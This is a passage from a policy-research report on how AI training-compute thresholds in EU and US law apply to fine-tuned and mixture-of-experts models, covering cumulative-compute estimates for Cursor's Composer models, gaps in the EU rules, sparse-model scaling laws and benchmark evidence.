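Estimating the total requires a figure for the base. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and used another 15 trillion for K2.5, according to Synopticon Research's *AI Market Intelligence* (2026). If K2.5 started from K2's weights, both stages count:

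6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion = 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Kimi K2.5 is then below the European threshold, so Moonshot has no compute-based duty to notify the Commission. Composer 2 is above the threshold on each plausible reading of Robinson's statement.

| Meaning of the base's share | Cursor's own compute | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Both Kimi stages are a quarter of the total | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
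| Both Kimi stages are a fifth of the total | 2.3 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| The quarter covers only the K2.5 stage | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Synopticon Research suggests the second reading because Cursor's description of a fourfold scale-up could mean that Cursor added four times the base model's compute to what the base had already used. In the third reading, Cursor's own training is below 10^25, and the total exceeds that only because of the inherited compute.

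Robinson may have been comparing chip-hours or costs rather than operations. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, so either measure could exaggerate Cursor's share of the operations. But in the first reading, Cursor's operations would have to be overstated more than fourfold for the total to fall below 10^25, and ninefold for Cursor to fall below the one-third criterion.

On these estimates, Cursor would have to notify the Commission if it offers Composer 2 in the EU, but Moonshot would not. Cursor could object that a model specialised for coding isn't general-purpose. That might be hard to defend for a model built on a general-purpose one, especially as the Commission counts code as text. Cursor could instead accept that Composer 2 is general-purpose but argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models. That argument would be harder to make because Cursor's technical report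 describes Composer 2 as a "frontier-level coding model".

The later Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi base. Build Fast with AI (2026) describes a chart in which the two Kimi stages account for 15% of the model's compute and Cursor's training for 85%. If that is right, the total is about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the American threshold of 10^26. Cursor has announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed both thresholds.

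### The American wording

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no equivalent of the one-third criterion. Both count later "material modifications" as well as the original training run, but neither makes clear whether the original run counts when another company carried it out.

Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 6 × 10^24 of its own. If the original run counts, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, and the company has made a frontier model by adding about 6% more compute. If only its own operations count, the total is 6% of the 10^26 threshold. The first reading fits the text better, since the definitions concern how much compute went into a model. But under that reading, any company that fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 could also become a frontier developer, as long as the change is "material", a word that neither definition explains.

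The abandoned AI Diffusion rule was closer to the European approach, because a model derived from an open one stayed exempt if its further training fell below a set amount. A similar minimum in the state laws would remove the uncertainty about small modifications.

### Gaps in the European rules

A model can cross 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the modification used 31% of the original model's training compute, so the second company is not a provider under the indicator. The first company's model stays below the threshold at 8 × 10^24. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

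The gap widens when several companies modify a model in turn. If a model starts at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, one company adds 30%, and a second adds 30% of the new total, the result is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither company has added more than a third of the compute of the model it received, but the second company's addition is 39% of the first model's compute. The guidelines don't specify which of these two models "the original model" refers to, and whether the second company has to notify the Commission depends on which is meant.

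When the original model's training compute is unknown, the guidelines provide substitute figures for deciding whether a modifier has become a provider, but none for the inherited part of the cumulative total. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a closed model without systemic risk is clearly a provider, since the substitute figure is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. But the original model could have taken anything from about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP to train, so the total could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Requiring the original provider to disclose its figure to modifiers would solve this.

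The criterion works least well for merging without training. A company that joins several specialist models and calculates the router's weights directly uses almost no training compute, even if the combined weights took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider by applying the underlying test of significant change. Under the guidelines, when several organisations contribute experts to a joint project, the coordinator is usually the provider, but a company that downloads finished models and joins them is not coordinating such a project.

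## How much sparsity lowers the compute needed for a given training loss

A sparse model can reach a given training loss with fewer operations than a dense one. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a reduction of about sevenfold for a very sparse model that took roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The European threshold is about two thousand times higher, so applying this reduction to models near the threshold is a large extrapolation.

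### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many mostly small training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, its amount of training text or its compute. The standard law for dense models, often called the Chinchilla law after a model from 2022, is

L = c + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more training text.

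*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) fitted this law to small dense models. With its constants, the predicted loss of a model with 1 billion parameters is 2.98 after training on 20 billion tokens and 2.87 after training on 40 billion.

Because training takes about 6ND operations, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The combination with the lowest loss is compute-optimal. Researchers compare architectures by finding a sparse model's dense-equivalent compute, which is the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. Dividing this by the sparse model's actual compute gives the saving, k. If k is 2, the sparse model needed half as many operations as the dense model.

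### Early evidence that the saving fades

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 512 experts per layer and three different routing methods. Their law adds the number of experts:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of active parameters. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit of adding experts levels off when there are very many. The constant b is negative, so adding experts lowers the loss, but c is positive, which makes the benefit smaller in larger models.

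The constants for their best routing method imply that a model with 1 billion active parameters and 64 experts performs like a dense model with about 3 billion parameters. Every model was trained on the same 130 billion tokens, so k is also about 3. The same formula gives a k of about 2 at 10 billion active parameters and 1.5 at 100 billion, and the benefit disappears at 937 billion.

Clark and colleagues cautioned that their numbers held only for training on 130 billion tokens, which is far too little text for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They expected the cutoff, the model size at which sparsity stops saving compute, to rise with more text. If it did not, sparsity would hardly matter for compute thresholds, because the saving would vanish at about the scale where the thresholds apply.

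### Varying the text and the size of the experts

Krajewski and colleagues dropped the fixed amount of text. They ran over 100 experiments, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, using a measure called granularity, G. At a granularity of 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size and each token goes to eight of them, so the number of active parameters stays the same. Their law is

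L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is now the number of total parameters. Smaller experts lower the loss, with diminishing returns. They also make the router more expensive, since it has to score more experts, and at some point the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

Krajewski and colleagues reversed the earlier conclusion, finding that the gap between sparse and dense models widens with scale when both are compute-optimal. They estimate that k, the factor by which sparsity lowers the compute needed for a given loss, is about 20 at a budget of 10^20 FLOP and more than 40 beyond 10^25. Dense models still perform better when both kinds have far too little training text, which is how Krajewski and colleagues explain Clark and colleagues' prediction that sparsity would lose its advantage in very large models.

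The direction of this result has held up better than its size. By the paper's formulas, its largest sparse models had about 86 million active parameters, so every sparse run used less than 10^20 FLOP. The figure of 40 therefore applies to models that would need at least 100,000 times as much compute as any sparse model trained for the paper.

### Sparsity when total size is limited

Adding experts costs few operations but a lot of memory. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models at Apple with budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. They varied the sparsity S, which they define as the share of experts that stay idle for each token, from 0 to 98%. Their law is

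L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ · N^γ)

The last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on the total number of parameters, N. The fitted value of λ is negative, so the fourth term shrinks as sparsity rises.

With no limit on total size, the loss fell steadily as sparsity rose, at every compute budget. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same number of operations covered more text. According to the fitted constants, a model with 90% of its experts idle needs a fifth to a quarter of the compute to match a dense model trained with 10^21 FLOP. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (August 2026) fits the same kind of law to new runs. It defines sparsity differently but reports the same trend at all five of its budgets, for sparsity between 50% and 98.1%.

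For a model of fixed total size, more sparsity lowers the compute needed for a given training loss only up to a point, beyond which the model uses too few parameters per token. Abnar and colleagues found that a dense model was the best choice for most compute budgets when total size was no more than about 500 million parameters.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) included memory limits in the calculation in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*. They trained more than 280 models, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, and fitted one law to dense and sparse models together. In that law, the number of experts changes how fast the loss falls with both model size and the amount of training text. The compute saving grows with the compute budget and the number of experts. At 10^22 FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the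 best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.

The best number of experts depends on the hardware that will run the model:

| Training budget (FLOP) | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

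A developer making a model for a single chip therefore has little to gain from sparsity at large budgets. This only weakly constrains the companies that the thresholds target, because they run their models on many chips at once. Limited memory also doesn't always favour dense models. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained dense and sparse models with the same 1.1 billion total parameters and the same budget, and the versions with two and four experts had lower loss than the dense model because they were trained on more text.

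### The sevenfold saving

Tian and colleagues, who work on the Ling models at the Chinese company Ant Group, fitted a law for k itself. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, mostly on budgets between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and tuned the training settings for each budget. Their formula is

k = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), with α = a + d log C

C is the compute budget and G is again granularity, defined slightly differently. Â is close to the share of experts that run for each token plus 0.016. The exponent is negative, so k rises as that share falls. Because of the added 0.016, the gain levels off in extremely sparse models. The constant d is also negative, so k grows with the budget.

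For a model that runs 3.1% of its experts and has a granularity of 12, the formula gives a k of about 5 at 3 × 10^20 FLOP and just over 7 at 10^22. Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction on a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens:

| | Ling-mini-beta (sparse) | Dense-6.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
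| Experts run per token | 13 of 385 | not applicable |
| Training compute by 6ND | 5.1 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

The final losses differed by about 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower loss: its introduction says the sparse model did, but its discussion of the training curves says the sparse model nearly matched the dense one. A gap that small makes little difference to k. If the losses were around 2, it would correspond to a difference in compute of somewhat less than a tenth.

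How the operations are counted matters more. Seven is the ratio of the models' active parameters, and the formula 6ND leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which are a larger share of the sparse model's work because its experts do so little arithmetic. Both models can process passages of about 8,000 tokens. If they were trained at that length, the attention formula in *CWM* gives a ratio of about 6. The parameter counts also leave out the vocabulary matrices, and including the output matrix would lower the ratio slightly further. Six or seven is a fair description of this pair of models, but "over seven" is at the high end of the estimates.

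This is still much less than the factor of 20 that Krajewski and colleagues estimated at a smaller budget. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier work's different definition of granularity, sparser starting design, and use of the same training settings for all experiments. The shared training settings cast the most doubt on the larger figure, because poorly tuned dense models would make sparse ones look better than they are.

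Other design choices may shift k. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) considers five variables and compares five earlier laws, none of which covers all the variables, then proposes one that does. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the best division of compute between experts and attention changes with both the budget and the sparsity. A study that keeps the division fixed could therefore underestimate how much compute a well-designed large model would save. The effect is probably modest, since Tian and colleagues saw little change in performance when attention's share of the operations ranged from 20% to 50%.

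### Sparse models still need the data

In October 2026, Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, proved a limit on what sparsity can save. They compare a mixture that runs all its experts on every input with one that runs only a few. For both, the error from having limited data is at most of the order of

(K · p + r)/n

where K is the total number of experts, p is the number of parameters in each, r is the number in the router and n is the number of training examples. (The full result also has logarithmic factors and, for sparse models, an extra cost for routing.) The number of experts that run for each input doesn't reduce the main term. Running 2 experts out of 64 saves most of the arithmetic, but training still has to find good values for all 64.

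Ghosh and colleagues also proved that for the simplest kind of expert, a linear function, no estimation method can do substantially better in the worst case. Real language models may be far from the worst case. In experiments on small networks with four experts and synthetic data, they roughly confirmed how fast the error falls with more examples. They didn't vary the number of experts, so they didn't test the paper's most interesting claim.

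The theorem fits what the scaling studies found. Sparse models reach a given loss with fewer operations partly because they train on more text. According to the fits by Tian and colleagues, the best sparse model at 10^20 FLOP trains on about 1.5 times as much text as the best dense one. Extrapolating to 10^25 FLOP gives a ratio of about 2.2. Developers of models near the threshold may not have that much good text, and Jha and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models depended on not repeating text too often. A shortage of text would therefore reduce k for the models that the thresholds are meant to sort.

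### What a saving means for the thresholds

If a sparse model needs k times less compute than a dense model to reach the same loss, a sparse model trained with 10^25/k FLOP matches the loss of a dense model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. The same calculation applies to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Saving k | Sparse compute that matches a dense model at 10^25 | Sparse compute that matches a dense model at 10^26 | Dense-equivalent compute of a sparse model at 10^25 |
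|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |

If k is 7, a sparse model trained with a seventh of the compute that triggers the European presumption of systemic risk could have the same loss as a dense model trained at the threshold. Its developer could then use almost seven times as much compute before having to notify the Commission.

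DeepSeek-V3 was trained with between 3.7 and 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so it matches a dense model trained with 10^25 FLOP if sparsity reduces the compute needed by a factor k of at least 2.5 to 2.7. Small experiments with very sparse models have measured much larger savings. DeepSeek-V3's dense-equivalent compute therefore seems likely to be above the European threshold, though those experiments don't show this directly.

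The table compares models only by loss, but the law is about capabilities. Two models with equal loss can differ on practical tasks, especially ones that depend on reasoning or careful reading.

### Why k is uncertain near 10^25

The published scaling laws all predict that sparsity helps at small scale, but their predictions for models near the threshold differ widely. The table uses each paper's stated figure where there is one, and otherwise a figure calculated from the paper's formula and fitted constants.

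| Law | k in or near the tested range | k extrapolated to a sparse run of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 64 experts | About 3 | None (the benefit ends at about 7 × 10^23) |
| Krajewski and colleagues, best granularity | About 20 | More than 40 |
| Abnar and colleagues, 90% of experts idle | 4 to 5 | Several hundred |
| Tian and colleagues, 3.1% of experts running | 5 to 7 | About 15 |

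The designs differ, so the rows shouldn't match exactly, but that can't explain a range from nothing to several hundred. The highest figure is surely wrong. It comes from the law that Abnar and colleagues fitted, in which the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and text is about 1.40 for a dense model and 1.25 for one with 90% of its experts idle. A sparse model could then reach losses that no dense model could match, and at those losses k would be infinite. This is implausible, since a large enough dense network should be able to imitate a sparse one. The laws from Krajewski et al. and Ludziejewski et al. rule it out by giving both kinds of model the same minimum loss. All of these formulas can describe small models well and still give absurd answers for large ones.

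Abnar and colleagues also tested how well their law predicted the loss of models sparser than those they had fitted it to. It explained 99% of the variation in loss among the fitted models, but only 68% among the held-out models, which had 98% sparsity. Tian and colleagues' law did better in a similar test. They fitted it to cases where k was below 6, and it predicted the loss well for higher k. This is some reason to trust their law slightly beyond the tested range, but 10^25 FLOP is more than four orders of magnitude above the compute used in most of their runs.

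Even a good fit leaves a large error in k, because loss falls slowly with compute. In the dense law from Krajewski and colleagues, lowering the reducible part of the loss by 1% takes about 17% more compute. Their sparse law had a typical error of 0.019 on held-out models. At the loss they predict for a sparse model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an error of that size changes the dense-equivalent compute by about 40%. k is also sensitive to rounding. Their published constants give a k of about 28 for that model, but reducing the two exponents in the dense law by 0.0005, which is within the rounding, raises it to 35.

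Researchers also disagree about whether k should grow with scale. It stays roughly the same at every compute budget if adding experts changes only the constants in a scaling law, but keeps growing if adding them changes the exponents. For example, if the reducible loss falls as C^−0.050 for dense models and C^−0.055 for sparse ones, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies k by 2.5, although few experiments could reliably distinguish those exponents. The theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) addresses when extra experts mainly affect the constants. In those cases, a measured sevenfold saving would still be about sevenfold at the threshold and wouldn't rise to 15 or 40.

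Finally, k depends on the dense model chosen for comparison. Tian and colleagues trained their models on more than three times the compute-optimal amount of text, because companies often do so to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A dense model with the best balance of size and text would reach the same loss with fewer operations, which would lower k. Poor training settings for the dense model raise k, because it then needs more operations to reach that loss. Better data lowers the loss of both kinds of model, so comparing a newer sparse model with a dense model from 2023, when legislators were settling on these thresholds, would give a much higher k, with little of the increase due to sparsity.

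A regulator adjusting the thresholds for sparsity would have to specify the dense baseline, the training data and the range of budgets for a single value of k to be meaningful. The experiments support a k of several for a very sparse, well-trained model at around 10^22 FLOP. For a model at 10^25 FLOP, 2 to 7 is a reasonable planning range for k, but the true value could be higher.

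## Whether training compute predicts task performance equally well for sparse and dense models

Sparse models tend to recall more facts than dense models trained with the same number of operations. Their advantage on mathematics and other reasoning tasks is smaller and less reliable. In some experiments, adding experts eventually made a model worse at these tasks.

### Memorization and reasoning

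*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) starts with a mathematical argument about single-layer transformers. The reasoning problem is to decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a network. The attention component has to collect the relevant connections and pass them on as a list of numbers. The list must be long enough to hold this information, and adding experts doesn't lengthen it. A sparse model that is too narrow therefore can't solve the problem however many experts it has, while a somewhat wider dense model can.

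For memorization, however, a sparse model can use fewer active parameters than a dense one because each expert can store a share of the facts. To memorize n arbitrary yes-or-no labels, a dense transformer needs roughly n parameters. A sparse transformer needs about the same total, but only about √(n · m) of them active, where m is the model's width. For a million labels and a width of 100, that is about 10,000 active parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

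Jelassi and colleagues tested both ideas on small models with several layers. In one task, a model memorized a phone book of invented names and numbers. The largest phone book it could recall depended on its total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, a model had to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Extra experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

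The researchers then trained dense and sparse models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Sparse models matched dense ones of the same total size on questions about world knowledge but did worse on common sense and mathematics.

All the models in each set trained on the same amount of text, so a sparse model used far fewer operations than a dense one of the same total size. This result is therefore not evidence that sparse models reason badly for their compute. If reasoning depends mainly on active parameters, it also depends mainly on training compute, and in much the same way for both architectures. However, a count of operations underestimates a sparse model's knowledge.

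Jelassi and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models with equal loss on held-out text. The sparse models scored higher on tests of knowledge and about the same on tests of reasoning. This suggests that when a sparse model needs less compute to reach a given loss, the reduction is about the same for reasoning and larger for knowledge.

### When extra experts make reasoning worse

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable result for reasoning. They trained sparse models on 125 billion tokens. Each layer had 8 to 256 experts, of which 2 to 16 ran for each token. Adding experts while keeping the number that run constant barely changes the training compute, so the experiment isolates the effect of sparsity.

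Adding experts always lowered the training loss, and it also raised scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as experts were added. Sparser models did better at mathematics when few parameters were active, but denser models overtook them as the number of active parameters, and therefore compute, increased. The same reversal appeared in programming when the models were trained on a corpus of mostly Python code.

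The effect remained after reinforcement learning, and also when the team took the most common of 128 answers to each problem. It also remained in the pre-trained models when the team removed the training data most closely related to GSM8K, although it changed somewhat after reinforcement learning.

Nakamura and colleagues think the experts had too little text to learn from. Reasoning scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter. With 125 billion tokens, a model reaches that ratio at about 6 billion total parameters, and adding more experts beyond that lowers its reasoning scores. Large commercial models train on much more text. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 22 tokens per total parameter, close to the best ratio in these experiments. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more text could also make sparser models better at reasoning.

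The reversal is therefore weak evidence about models near the legal thresholds, especially because every run used less than 10^22 FLOP. It does show that a model with lower loss can be worse at mathematics than another model with the same compute. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process both images and text. At constant average compute, loss kept falling as the models became sparser, but the average score on ten benchmarks peaked and then declined.

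### Sparse and dense models with matched budgets

In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) compared sparse and dense models trained with 5 × 10^20 FLOP each. Sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters on the average of 14 benchmarks and on the average of the two reasoning tests among them. By the formula 6ND, each sparse model could train on about 280 billion tokens with that compute, and the dense model on only about 83 billion.

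Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, made the test harder by also keeping total parameters equal. After tuning the design of both architectures, they trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. The best activation ratio was about 20% at both sizes. They then compared a sparse 7-billion-parameter model at that ratio with a dense one trained with 1.9 times as much compute.

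| Test | Dense, 5.45 × 10^21 FLOP | Sparse, 2.86 × 10^21 FLOP | Sparse, same compute, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 32.3 | 35.1 | 30.9 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 36.0 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| BBH (mixed difficult tasks) | 58.0 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

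The sparse model did better on 12 of the 16 tests in the paper's tables, including both mathematics tests and three of the five programming tests. This suggests a compute saving k of about 2 or slightly more, although many of the margins are small.

The last column is for a sparse model trained with the same compute but on a smaller set of text, repeated several times. That model won only four tests. Its score on MMLU, where each question has four options, was no better than guessing. Sparse 7-billion-parameter models with activation ratios other than 20% also did worse on average than the dense model with nearly twice the compute.

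Current large models are much sparser than the 20% optimum. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and Kimi K2.5 uses about 3%. But Li and colleagues held total size constant, and Abnar and colleagues also found that sparsity helps only up to a point under that condition.

Two other comparisons of models trained on equal amounts of text give similar results. Li and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek model with 2.5 billion active parameters that matched a dense model with 7 billion, which corresponds to a k of about 2.8. *DECO* (2026) describes a sparse design that runs 20% of its selectable experts on average and matches a dense model of the same total size on common-sense tests. Jelassi and colleagues got worse results with older designs, so some of the weakness they observed may come from the design of the experts rather than from sparsity itself.

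Two sparse models trained with equal compute can still differ in skills. Chen and colleagues also trained a looped model, which passes each token through the same middle layers several times. Every pass counts towards training compute, so the developer has to multiply the operations in those layers by the number of passes. The researchers compared the looped model, which had 1.3 billion total parameters, with an ordinary sparse model that had 2.9 billion. Both used about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. With four passes, the looped model scored 41.5% on GSM8K, against 42.9% for the larger model, but only 27.1% on TriviaQA, against 39.8%. The larger model was also trained on about twice as much text, so its size may not account for the whole difference in knowledge.

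These benchmarks consist of questions and short programming problems, and don't cover agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools such as a web browser. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a dense model with 14 billion parameters and a sparse one with 30 billion total and 3 billion active as starting points for training agents. The sparse model is cheaper to run and has more room to improve. But its routing can collapse onto a few experts during reinforcement learning, and GRPO, a standard training method, fails on it unless modified. The same number of operations could therefore produce different levels of agent skill in the two architectures, and it is hard to predict which would do better.

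### Compute and scores across released models

Controlled experiments are small. Released models are much larger, but they differ in many ways besides architecture. The most detailed published regression comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related their training compute to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

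log(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, C is its training compute, and β measures how fast scores rise with compute. The period term accounts for better methods over time, and the developer term for differences between companies. The left side, the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores change slowly.

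A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute alone accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, and the whole equation accounts for 53%. Among the main developers' larger models, the same increase raises the log-odds by only 0.47, which would raise a score from 50% to 61%.

Training compute predicts task performance only loosely, even among models from one company. After allowing for compute, developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On a harder mathematics test, the factor was 186. Some of this variation arises because most of the models are fine-tuned versions of 211 base models, and the researchers usually gave each version the token count of its base. Several models can therefore have the same recorded compute but quite different scores.

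Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They get this figure by using the regression to divide up the scores of individual top models, so it doesn't measure how accurately compute predicts those scores.

The regression has no term for architecture, and it seems to overstate the compute of at least one important sparse model. The appendix lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches an estimate that mistakenly uses total parameters and is 18 times the estimate from active parameters. If the other sparse models have the same problem, the regression makes all of them look inefficient. A model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions and a true k of 4 would appear to need 4.5 times more compute than a comparable dense model. DeepSeek has the lowest estimated efficiency of the ten main developers, possibly in part because of this error.

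### Separating sparsity from other causes

With active parameters in the compute formula, the regression could estimate the effect of sparsity from one extra term, s · A, where A is 1 for a sparse model and 0 for a dense one. The saving would then be

k = 10^(s/β)

With the published β of 0.79, a k of 2 would raise a score of 50% to 56%, and a k of 7 would raise it to 66%. Adding a term that multiplies A by log₁₀ C would test whether scores rise faster with compute for sparse models than for dense ones. If they did, no single correction factor would work at every scale.

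Having few models to compare is a manageable problem. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the 41-fold range means a typical model's efficiency differs from the prediction by about a factor of 4. With 30 dense and 30 sparse models, an estimated k of 4 would have a 95% range of roughly 2 to 8. The actual range would be wider, because models from the same company are not independent.

Release date is a more serious problem because most recent strong models are sparse. A regression with terms for both period and sparsity could attribute the same improvement to either one. The period term in the published regression implies that methods became 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last periods, and some of that gain may come from the spread of sparse designs.

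*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one capability score, which rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope comes from three families of Llama models, all of them dense. The paper uses this slope to estimate how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and the results range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction per year. These estimates combine any gain from sparsity with gains from other methods.

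Comparing only models released at the same time would help isolate the effect of sparsity, but not completely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many apparent gains over time come from methods that work better at larger scale, while the compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If sparsity saves more at larger scale, its benefit could appear in a regression as an effect of compute, date or architecture, depending on which terms are included.

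Data and post-training can have larger effects than sparsity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, notes that reasoning training and longer answers raised OpenAI's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77% with little extra training compute. In a regression comparing a sparse reasoning model with an older dense chatbot, much of that gain would look like an effect of architecture. The cleanest comparison would use sparse and dense models from one developer, trained on the same text and tested before post-training.

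Two results on inference efficiency don't fill this gap, because neither compares sparse and dense models at equal training compute. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that sparse models got the best accuracy for a given number of inference operations on difficult science and mathematics questions. *MobileMoE* (2026) reports that small sparse models matched leading dense ones with a quarter to half as many inference operations.

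### One threshold for both architectures

A single compute threshold can serve as a first filter for both architectures. A k between 2 and 7 is small next to the 41-fold range in efficiency among models from the same developers, so correcting for sparsity would remove only a modest part of the error. But that part is mostly in one direction, because sparse models tend to be more capable than expected from their compute, especially in knowledge. A regulator that worries most about missing dangerous models should therefore base the common threshold on sparse models.

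A correction factor is harder to justify because it would depend on the skill. It could be large for factual knowledge. For mathematics, the matched comparisons suggest a factor of about 2 to 3 with enough training text, and the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues suggest that extra experts can reduce performance when there is too little. These studies measured trivia, school mathematics and short programs, rather than the dangerous abilities that mainly concern regulators, such as hacking or helping to make weapons.

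A regulator could get better evidence by commissioning matched pairs of dense and sparse models, each trained with 10^23 FLOP, and having testers measure the relevant abilities directly. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of hardware costs, each training run would cost about $70,000, so ten pairs would cost about $1.4 million, plus staff and tuning. The results would still need extrapolating by a factor of 100 to reach the European threshold, compared with more than 1,000 for the experiments by Li and colleagues.

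The comparison with dense models matters less as fewer developers train them at the frontier. If nearly all new models are sparse, a regulator can base a threshold on the compute and capabilities of current models, without estimating how much compute a dense model would have needed. The comparison still matters for thresholds chosen in 2023, and for judging whether training with 10^25 or 10^26 operations now produces a more capable model than legislators expected.

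A single correction factor for all sparse models would treat Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 28% of its parameters for each token, the same as Kimi K2.5, which uses about 3%. Any correction would have to vary with the activation ratio and the amount of training text, and a regulator would need both figures from the developer.

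## Which sparse models fall below the thresholds

Most of the large sparse models with published parameter and token counts took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and none took as much as 10^26. Those below 10^25 include the main open models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba released in 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is so close to the European threshold of 10^25 that whether it falls below depends on exactly how its training compute is counted.

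### Models with published figures

The parameter and token counts in this table come from the developers, while the compute figures are estimates. All but one of the estimates use the formula 6ND with active parameters, so they leave out post-training and the comparisons between tokens in attention.

| Model | Released | Total / active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
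|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 / 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 / 17 | 22 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Previewed April 2025 | about 2,000 / 288 | 30 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 520% |
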